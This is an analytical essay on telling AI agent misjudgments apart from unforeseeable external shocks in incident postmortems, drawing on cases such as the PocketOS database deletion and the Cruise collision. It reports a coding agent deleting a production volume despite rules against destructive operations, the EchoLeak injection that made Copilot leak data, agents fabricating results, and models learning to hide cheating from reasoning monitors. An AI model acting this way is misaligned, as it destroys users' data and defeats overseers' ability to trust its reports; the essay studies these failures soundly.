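# Separating Agent Misjudgment from Unforeseeable Shocks in AI Agent Failure Analysis

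## What separates a misjudgment from an unforeseeable shock

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database, with little or no human direction between steps. When an agent fails, the people responsible for it need to know how much of the loss came from a poor decision and how much from an event that nobody could reasonably have planned for. A poor decision is a reason to change the agent, but no change may be needed if the loss came from bad luck.

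Such an inquiry usually takes the form of a postmortem, a practice AI developers adopted from software operations. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large systems, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to limit the damage, the root causes and the follow-up meant to prevent a repeat. Google's engineers write postmortems without blame, on the assumption that everyone involved "did the right thing with the information they had". They do so because people who fear punishment hide problems, and because an organisation can fix its systems but cannot "fix" its people. The second reason is much weaker for an AI agent, whose developers can retrain it or rewrite its instructions. The people investigating an agent's failure therefore have to find out whether it did the right thing with the information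 it had, instead of assuming that it did.

Investigators work from the trajectory, the full record of one run: the agent's messages and actions and what the environment returned. Each step, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe it, holds the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the observation that comes back. Even with all this in hand, they warn, a developer may be unable to say whether a failure reflects a real defect, an environmental condition, a sampling artifact or some mixture. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can act differently on the same task.)

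### Exogenous events, misjudgments and shocks

An exogenous event is one whose occurrence does not depend on what the agent did. The idea comes from research on planning under uncertainty, where *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines exogenous events as changes of state "beyond the control of the decision maker", each with some probability of occurring. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) gives a stricter version. At time t, the agent picks an action knowing the state of its own system and every outside input so far. The next outside input is drawn only after that, from a distribution that may depend on earlier inputs but not on the action just taken. The agent sees that input before it chooses its action at time t + 1.

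Under the stricter definition, the agent cannot affect whether an exogenous event occurs, but it may greatly affect the consequences. For example, having a backup doesn't prevent a cloud provider's outage, but it determines whether the data survive. An exogenous event may also be quite predictable, because earlier inputs can contain warnings of later ones. The older definition is looser because it allows an event's probability to depend on the state of the world, which the agent's own earlier actions may have shaped. If a service cuts off a client for sending too many requests, the log appears to show an outside failure, but the event is not exogenous in the strict sense if the agent sent those requests.

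An action is a misjudgment, whatever its outcome, if it is worse than what a careful agent would have done with the information it had or could easily have obtained. Randomness inside the agent does not excuse a misjudgment. If an agent makes a needed backup in nine runs out of ten, skipping it in the tenth is still a misjudgment.

An unforeseeable shock is an exogenous event that was too improbable, given the information available at the time, to justify the precautions needed to handle it. Unlike in everyday usage, an event can be unforeseeable in this sense even if people knew it could happen and had a figure for its probability, provided that preparing for it would have taken more resources than it was worth.

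Many agent failures are neither misjudgments nor unforeseeable shocks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 40 runs this was a wrong decision made on adequate information, in 25 a fabricated fact or result, and in 10 an observation that the agent misread or dropped. Another 19 runs began with garbled handoffs between agents, faulty tool interfaces or defective task descriptions. Only one began with a fault in the external environment. This is weak evidence that shocks are rare, because the tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The paper also did not check the model's labels against those of human annotators.

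Most agent benchmarks leave almost no room for shocks. Their environments change only when the agent acts, as Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAIA2*. Their own benchmark simulates a smartphone with email, calendar and similar apps, and its environment changes even when the agent does nothing. Messages arrive on schedule, and one set of tasks adds random tool failures and irrelevant events.

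### Two questions

In a postmortem, a loss counts against an agent's judgment only if it would not have happened had the agent acted differently, and if the risk could have been known and addressed with reasonable precautions. The second condition is close to the test courts use for negligence.

On the available accounts, an AI agent's misjudgment, rather than an outside event, led to the deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026. PocketOS is a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the firm's staging environment, a copy kept for testing. It hit a credential problem and tried to get round it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold live data. Asked afterwards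 why it had done this, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume or read the provider's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain itself produces an explanation whether or not it is the true one. The trajectory is better evidence, because it shows whether the agent opened the documentation before it ran the command.

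An external cause can still be foreseeable. In December 2025, a power cut that Waymo did not cause darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of the company's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already urged developers and regulators to plan for emergencies that overwhelm the remote staff who assist such cars, and a federal advisory committee had recommended contingency planning in late 2024. Waymo could reply that its procedures had coped with smaller outages and that this one was extraordinary. Whether the outage counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how specifically it is described, since power cuts are common but ones on that scale are not.

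A fault inside a system can also surprise the people who built it. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, so that a session left idle for more than an hour would discard its old reasoning once. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, which would look like misjudgment in a trajectory. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product, and finding the root cause took over a week.

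A fault can surprise its developers and still have been foreseeable. When Anthropic later ran its automated code review on the change that introduced the bug, with the relevant code repositories supplied, Opus 4.6 missed it and the newer Opus 4.7, released in April, caught it. What a careful developer can find with little effort therefore depends on the date, so in a postmortem, investigators have to judge a change by the standard of the day it went out.

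An agent's carelessness can also have no effect on the outcome. Computing reports that PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, kept backups on the same volume as the data they protected. If an agent using such a system skipped a sensible backup shortly before a fault wiped the volume, its choice would be poor, but the backup would have been lost too.

### Preparing, noticing and responding

An agent can judge well or badly at three points: before a shock, when it can take precautions; at the onset, when it can notice that something has changed; and afterwards, when it can limit the damage. Being excused at one point does not excuse the agent at the next. For example, an agent that had no reason to expect an outage may still misjudge by ignoring the error messages, or by resuming a half-finished job without checking what survived.

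The San Francisco outage illustrates all three factors, preparation, noticing and response, if we treat Waymo and its cars as the agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first, a protocol the company adopted out of caution early in its deployment. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and the delayed replies left some cars adding to the congestion. Waymo says it is now "refining" the protocol to match its current scale, which is close to an admission that the fleet had outgrown it. Noticing also seems to have been a weak point, because Waymo's remedy is an update that gives the cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross such intersections more decisively. As the outage continued and officials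 asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo responded by pausing the service, having the cars pull over and returning them to depots in waves.

Agents built on language models seem to do badly at the second and third of these moments. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trajectory contained evidence against the agent's error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or state. Typically the agent replanned its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Nearly all these errors came from the agents themselves, so the figures are only indirect evidence about shocks, but an agent that overlooks evidence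 of its own mistake may well overlook the first signs of an outage.

Whether an agent notices an event also depends on what reaches it. In the environments that Froger and colleagues built, a notification policy selects which events appear in the agent's context. The default setting shows high-priority events and filters out minor ones. The clock keeps running while the model reasons, so events can arrive before it finishes. An agent that doesn't respond to an event may have ignored it, or the policy may have filtered it out.

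### Whose foresight

That last possibility concerns the people around the agent rather than the agent itself. At least two other parties make choices that decide how a shock turns out. The developer builds the model and its harness, the software that assembles the model's context, calls its tools and tracks its progress. The deployer puts the agent to work and decides which systems it may act on and what information it receives.

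The PocketOS deletion involved all of these and a cloud provider, Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface.

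Each party could have foreseen a different risk. The agent had reason to expect that deleting a volume it had not identified might destroy live data. PocketOS had reason to worry about storing a token with full permissions on a disk where an agent could find it. Railway must have foreseen mistaken deletions, because its dashboard delayed them. Computing reports that PocketOS's founder blamed Railway more than Cursor, while many commenters thought PocketOS was at least as much at fault. These views are compatible, because several parties can share blame to different degrees.

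Whether a fault counts as internal also depends on what "the agent" includes. Claude Code's lost reasoning was an internal fault if the agent includes its harness, but an external one if the agent is only the model. Postmortems can blame the wrong component. Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators who labelled the collection blamed some other agent in 21 of those 25 runs. Some of those agents may have erred earlier in the run, but none of them wrote the answer that counted as the failure.

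### The migration case

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two questions. An agent has to migrate a database from one server to another and can take a backup first, which costs 1. If the provider has an outage during the migration, the owner loses 100 without a backup and nothing further with one. In version A, the chance of an outage is 2% because the provider's public status page has announced maintenance for that day. In version B, there is no such notice and the chance is 0.1%. In both versions, the agent skips the backup, the outage happens and the owner loses 100.

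Multiplying the chance of an outage by the loss it would cause gives the expected loss from skipping, which is 0.02 × 100 = 2 in version A and 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 in version B.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outage | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of skipping the backup | 2 | 0.1 |
| Cost of taking the backup | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice beforehand | Back up | Skip |
| What the agent did | Skipped | Skipped |
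| Result | 100 lost | 100 lost |

Skipping the backup was therefore wrong in A and right in B. Skipping is the better choice only when the chance of an outage is below 1%, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of the backup. Over a thousand migrations under the conditions of A, an agent that always skips loses about 2,000 to some twenty outages, while an agent that always backs up spends 1,000. Under the conditions of B, always skipping loses about 100 to a single outage, while always backing up still costs 1,000.

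The agent's choice made the same difference in both versions, since a backup would have cut the loss from 100 to 1. The versions differ only in what the agent could have foreseen, so its choice has to be judged ex ante, on what it could know before the outcome. In hindsight (ex post), the two disasters look identical, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to think worse of it. This problem arises regularly in large deployments. A company whose agents run 10,000 migrations a year under the conditions of B should expect about ten losses of 100 even if the agents choose correctly every time, and its postmortems will cover those ten and none of the 9,990 that went well.

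The verdicts depend on four assumptions. The outage is exogenous, so taking a backup does not change its probability. The backup works and is stored where the outage cannot reach it. The loss of 100 includes all its consequences, so a certain loss of 2 is as bad as a 2% chance of losing 100. In version A, the agent could read the status page with almost no effort, so skipping the backup was a misjudgment even if the agent never looked. If the deployer had cut the agent off from the web, the agent could not easily have learned of the announcement, and the failure of foresight would have been the deployer's. The verdicts depend on the cost of the backup as well as the probability of an outage. If a backup cost 0.05 instead of 1, the 0.1% risk in version B would justify taking one, and the same outage would no longer count as an unforeseeable shock.

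## How investigators trace the causes of an agent incident

The migration case is easy to judge because we know the chance of an outage, the cost of a backup and what the agent could have read. After a real incident, investigators have to work these out from logs, interviews and the accounts of companies that may face lawsuits. Most of their methods come from manufacturing, defence and aviation, and differ mainly in how much of the surrounding organisation they cover.

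### Four ways of finding causes

In the simplest method, the five whys, an investigator asks why a failure happened, then why its cause happened, and so on about five times. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind much of Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped because an overload blew its fuse. The overload came from a dry bearing, and the bearing was dry because the oil pump drew too little oil. The pump drew too little because its shaft was worn, and the shaft had worn because nothing kept metal scrap out of the pump. A new fuse would have restarted the machine only until the next overload, whereas a strainer on the pump solved the problem. The method is quick, but it follows a single chain of causes, and most "why" questions have several true answers. Asked why the owner in the migration case lost 100, one investigator may cite the outage and another the lack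 of a backup, and their next four questions will then have little in common.

A fault tree maps the combinations of events that could cause a loss. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the loss at the top and asks what would produce it, joining the answers with an AND gate if all of them must occur together and with an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst breaks down each answer the same way until the remaining events have probabilities that are known or easy to estimate. The smallest combinations of these events that are enough to cause the loss are called minimal cut sets.

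In the migration case, the loss of 100 requires an outage AND the lack of a usable backup. The backup may be missing because the agent skipped it, OR unusable because it was stored where the outage could affect it. Suppose backups always work and the agent skips them in one run out of ten. The chance of a loss per run is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 in version A and 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 in version B. Multiplying the outage probability by the skip rate is valid only if skipping and outages are independent. An agent that reads the status page would skip backups less often on maintenance days, and the analyst would then need the skip rate for those days.

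The fault trees for A and B have the same shape and differ in one number. Both show that a backup would have prevented the loss, but not whether the agent should have made one, because a fault tree does not include the burden of taking a precaution.

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from studies of American military aviation accidents. It sorts causes into four levels by their distance from the accident: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). An investigator starts with the act closest to the accident, classifies it as an error or a rule violation, and then looks for causes at each higher level. Skipping the backup would be an error if the agent misjudged the risk and a violation if its instructions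 required a backup. A missing web connection would be a precondition. If the deployer scheduled the job for a maintenance day, that would be unsafe supervision, and a company policy of rewarding fast migrations would be an organisational influence.

HFACS is awkward here because it starts from an unsafe act. Nobody acted unsafely in version B, but an investigator filling in the form will probably record the skipped backup as an unsafe act.

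Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to replace the view of accidents as chains of causes. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can occur even if no part breaks. A controller may be a person, a program, a manager or a regulator. Each one gives commands and receives feedback. It also relies on a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls, and many accidents begin when that model is wrong.

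Her method for investigating accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), has five parts. Investigators establish the events, the hazard and the safety limit that the system breached. They draw the control structure, showing who could command what and what feedback they received. For each controller, they work out what it did, how it understood the situation and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for problems in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication between organisations or safeguards that have weakened over the years. Finally, they recommend changes.

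Investigators applying CAST to version A would ask how the provider's maintenance notice could have reached the agent. They might find that the deployer had blocked web access, or that the agent had access but no instruction to look for the notice. CAST takes far longer than the five whys. It also produces an unranked list of inadequate controls, so it does not establish how much of the loss to attribute to each party.

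### Where the questions stop

All four methods leave the investigator to decide when to stop. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that people tracing an accident backwards tend to stop when they run out of information, or when they reach a familiar cause that they know how to fix. These practical reasons have little to do with which cause mattered most. Depending on where they stop, investigators of an AI agent incident can record its cause as "agent error", "bad permissions" or "outside event".

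The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 is a good example, partly because PocketOS and Railway agree on the central facts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reproduces the same command as Railway's Abdelwahab, a single request to delete a volume. They also agree that the token was account-wide and the deletion immediate. Only Crane explains what the token was for. He writes that he had created it to add and remove web domains, and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task.

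Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including a project token, which works only within one project and can be limited further to one environment. Both may be partly right. The project token, as he describes it, limits where its holder can act, but he does not mention a way to let a token change domains without also letting it delete volumes.

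Their accounts of the damage differ mainly because they wrote at different times. Crane posted his on Saturday, a day after the deletion, when his latest usable backup was three months old and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides confirm the data were back by Sunday, and that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS therefore lost about two days of normal operation rather than three months of records.

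Some press reports contained mistakes that change who appears to be at fault. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor and did not mention Railway, which leaves only the agent and its supposed maker to blame. Leib called Cursor Railway's own code editor, but Cursor belonged to neither Railway nor Anthropic. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, traces the deletion only as far back as the agent's misreading of a routine task.

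Even with the facts straight, the whys can end in at least four places, and the answer at each of them is true.

| Where the inquiry stops | Verdict | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume it had not identified | Agent error | Retrain or re-instruct the agent |
| The token gave full control of the account | Bad permissions | Issue narrower tokens |
| The interface deleted data at once | Unsafe provider design | Delay deletions |
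| A credential mismatch blocked the agent's task | Outside event | Possibly none |

The people involved stopped tracing the causes at different points. Railway's chief executive, whom Leib quotes, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, though he conceded that the old interface lacked a delay. In a later product update, Railway (2026) pointed to agents' lack of a person's intuition that production and staging are different. Crane called the episode a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design. He did not list PocketOS's own decision to keep the token in a file, which he attributes to Railway's failure to warn him what the token could do.

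"Outside event" is the weakest of the four verdicts. The credential mismatch was a cause, because the agent would not have deleted anything without it. But credential problems are routine in software work, and a careful agent would have stopped and asked. Crane also reports that Cursor's standing instructions and his project's rules both prohibited destructive operations. However, the prohibition the agent quoted afterwards covers destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. An HFACS analyst could therefore reasonably record either a violation or an error of judgment.

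Where investigators stop tracing causes matters less if they judge each choice separately. They follow every branch back as far as the evidence goes, mark each point where someone made a choice, and ask whether that choice contributed to the incident and whether whoever made it could have foreseen the result. The stopping point then affects which choices they judge, but no longer determines how they judge each one.

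### Hypotheses and the records that test them

Ezell and colleagues adapt the human-factors approach to AI agents and divide the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs and include its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (also called the harness). Contextual factors, which are specific to a deployment, are how the user defined the task, what the tools could do and what information was available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

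A coding assistant that has to add payments to a website could make any of the four kinds of cognitive error. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate. It might misunderstand what a subscription is and omit recurring billing. It might choose to write its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists. Or it might make the right choice but write code that does not handle errors.

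Ezell and colleagues admit that system and contextual factors overlap. For example, an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. If the formula is wrong, a developer could redesign it or explain the goal more clearly. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category points to a useful repair. This makes sense for preventing future incidents, but it is less helpful for settling responsibility because different people may control the two repairs.

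None of the three groups corresponds to an unforeseeable shock. Contextual factors include what may be outside events, such as a service refusing requests when it is busy, as well as deployers' choices, such as giving an agent more permissions than it needs. A cognitive error is not always the agent's own failing, because in this framework such errors arise from system and contextual factors. The framework produces hypotheses about causes but has no test for whether anyone could have foreseen the result.

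It is useful because it links each hypothesis to the records that would confirm or refute it. Suppose the agent in version A of the migration case skipped the backup without mentioning the maintenance notice. It may have had the notice in its input and overlooked it, which would be a cognitive error. It may have had no web access, which would be a contextual factor. Or its system prompt may have told it to avoid optional costs, which would be a system factor. The activity log shows whether the agent opened the status page and what text came back. The tool documentation and access settings show whether it could have opened the page, and investigators can read the system prompt to see whether it contained the instruction about costs.

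Ezell and colleagues list the records that help investigate each group of factors. System prompts, change logs and scaffolding logs help with system factors. User prompts, retrieved information, and the state and errors of tools help with contextual factors. For cognitive errors, they list the model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, details such as timestamps, and the settings and model access needed to re-run the incident. The records listed for cognitive errors also bear on the other two groups, so no record points only to a cognitive error. Because an investigator has to rule out the other causes, the list for cognitive errors seems too short. For example, it leaves out retrieved information, which an investigator needs to show that a notice was there for the agent to overlook.

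Investigators also need to read reasoning traces with care, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. The records may no longer exist. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. Investigators who start two months after an incident may therefore have little to examine.

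Without such records, investigators may be unable to determine the agent's role even in a well-understood incident. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues determined from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious text. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for a user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, two errors that call for different repairs.

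### Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages of March 2026 raise the same difficulty, because the public has only summaries and leaks. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four severe incidents hit the company's retail site in one week, and that one of them, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon acknowledged in a public reply that, in one of the recent incidents, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

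It is unclear which incident involved the wiki advice. Roytburg's headline connects it with the site's crash, but Amazon's statement gives no date. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports that customers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March and that the company lost nearly 120,000 orders. Amazon's internal reviewers counted its AI tool Q among the primary contributors. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the wiki advice was probably part of the 2 March incident, and the six-hour outage had some other cause.

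Amazon also maintains that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". It says an engineering team made a user error and the company's systems let the effects spread too far. Yet Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an Amazon meeting that listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards among the contributing factors to a series of incidents. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times found that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from a meeting document before the meeting. The two versions of the document do not show whether the removal was a correction or an attempt to protect the company's AI programme.

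Outside commentators settled on other causes. A critic at Last Week in AWS traced the incident to stale documents and a lack of safeguards against one person's mistake. Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, attributed it to the immaturity of language models in general. The incident is poor evidence for that view, since a person reading the same wiki might have given the same advice.

The agent in this case only gave advice, and an engineer acted on it. To judge the advice, investigators would need the wiki page as the agent retrieved it, including any date. They would also need the exact answer, to see whether the agent named its source. If the page was visibly old, a careful agent would have warned the engineer. If it looked current, the fault lies more with whoever maintained the wiki. Amazon has published neither the page nor the answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent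 misjudged. Either way, the outage was hardly an unforeseeable shock, because internal documentation goes out of date all the time and engineers sometimes follow bad advice.

### The Cruise collision

The record is much fuller for the collision of 2 October 2023, when a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's utilities regulator, and its appendix contained a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report and the analysis into one timeline, measured in seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

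| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane, during which time the taxi has sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for her and a human-driven Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
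| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

The outside investigation was not fully independent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. They left the assessment of the cars' safety to others. Smith (2024) pointed out that they documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not document General Motors'. Cruise also redacted parts of Exponent's analysis. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents show the company in the best possible light, which makes their unfavourable findings more credible than their favourable ones.

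Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver, who fled. The police found that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Cruise announced that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent's analysis contradicts this. The taxi's software gave the command to brake about half a second after she entered its lane, and the taxi would have avoided her if it had begun braking when she entered. Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted that fast. The first impact was therefore avoidable with a computer's reaction time but perhaps not with a person's, and whether it counts as a misjudgment depends on which standard applies. Koopman complains that Exponent switches between the two standards without settling on either.

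A human driver could have responded earlier. The taxi's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but did not consider that the two might collide. Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate her return to the taxi's lane as a contributing factor, and accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Cruise's published summary of Exponent's causes omits this finding. It says the taxi tracked both road users accurately before the Nissan hit her, and attributes the second collision to her being thrown into the taxi's path.

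The taxi's decision to move off after the collision, dragging the woman, was a separate one and is easier to judge. Moving off was worse than waiting by the standard of either a person or a machine. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was designed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, as the software did not register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but they were too late to stop the manoeuvre, which had begun one-twentieth of a second after the taxi halted. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known that something had been hit and would have investigated before driving on.

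The Nissan was also a but-for cause of the dragging, since it threw the pedestrian under the taxi, but that does not excuse the taxi's manoeuvre. Cruise employees called tracking the pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They may have been right about that exact sequence, but a robotaxi company can expect its cars to hit something that their sensors cannot place. A rule that the car should wait for remote staff would have covered this event even if nobody had imagined it. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, the designers made part of the misjudgment months or years before the collision.

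### Whether to assign blame

Many people who study accidents would object to searching for the party at fault. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, treats a finding of human error as the start of an inquiry. People usually do what makes sense to them, given what they know and the pressures on them, so the investigator still has to explain why the action seemed sensible. Leveson argues that blame draws attention to the person nearest the accident and leaves in place the conditions that will cause the next one. Google's blameless postmortems rest on a similar view, and on the fear that blame leads people to hide problems.

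By the morning after the collision, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the company's taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting reports that their car, and not the Nissan that had struck the pedestrian first, had caused the accident. In briefings that day, they did not point out the dragging to regulators and relied instead on a video, which connection problems interrupted in several meetings. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise's concern with establishing the Nissan's role got in the way of disclosing what its own car had done.

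Training can lead an AI agent to hide information, much as fear of losing a job can lead a person to. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. If developers penalise an agent based on its reasoning, they may therefore get less informative reasoning from later versions.

The case against blame is strongest when the aim is to prevent a repeat, but a court has to decide who pays. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note that an AI system is legally property and cannot be sued, while its autonomy makes it hard to link the harm to any person's decision. They propose that courts examine the system's conduct after the fact, treating its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would then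 use their findings to trace responsibility through a causal graph to the developers, deployers and users.

Developers can write a postmortem without naming a culprit, but training on a failed attempt requires them to take some position on what the agent did wrong. An algorithm that learns from scored attempts needs a score for each one. If developers give a failed attempt a low score, training makes the actions in it less likely, whether or not anyone meant to blame the agent. If they leave the attempt out, they in effect excuse the agent.

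Aviation deals with the conflict by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents to prevent more of them. Federal law stops litigants from using its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, so courts reach their own verdicts. AI developers could similarly establish the causes of an incident without asking who was at fault, and only then judge the agent's choices for training or for a claim. This separation would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because the same company often investigates the agent, retrains it and faces the lawsuit.

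## How software finds the step where a run went wrong

A company whose agent handles thousands of tasks a day cannot investigate every failed run as thoroughly as Cruise's lawyers investigated one collision. Researchers have therefore developed automated failure attribution, in which a program reads the trajectory of a failed run and identifies the decisive step, the agent that took it (many systems divide a task among several agents) and usually a category of error. Most of these programs use a language model to make the judgment, with varying amounts of help.

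The decisive step is the earliest error from which the run does not recover, so it is not always the first thing to go wrong. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents needed information from a PDF. The web-browsing agent failed to reach the documents at step 3 and failed to download a file at step 17. The agent in charge then made a sensible recovery by passing the job to an agent that specialised in files. At step 33 the file agent tried to open a document at a path that didn't exist, and the run got no further. The people who first labelled this run blamed step 3, but Barke and colleagues blame step 33.

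### Who&When and MAST

The first label came from Who&When, a dataset released in 2025 that has become the standard test. It contains 184 failed runs, each with a responsible agent and a decisive step chosen by human annotators. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 126 algorithm-generated runs have at most ten messages each, while the 58 hand-crafted ones average 52 and reach 130. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the first tests on the dataset, even the best reasoning models found the decisive step less than 15% of the time, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

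Newer models do much better on short runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, by asking them directly. The models found the decisive step in 43–52% of the short runs and 25–39% of the long ones. They named the right agent more often, in 57–82% of runs. The percentages imply that the test used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so one long run changes a score by almost four points and the ranking of the models is unreliable.

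A model that gives the wrong answer may still have the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues also trained very simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of small open models. In short runs, the best prompt for one 7-billion-parameter model found 14% of the decisive steps, while a probe found 48%. They conclude that the model encodes the answer but does not output it. They may be partly right, but they trained the probe on other labelled runs from the same dataset, so it may also have learned which steps these annotators tend to mark.

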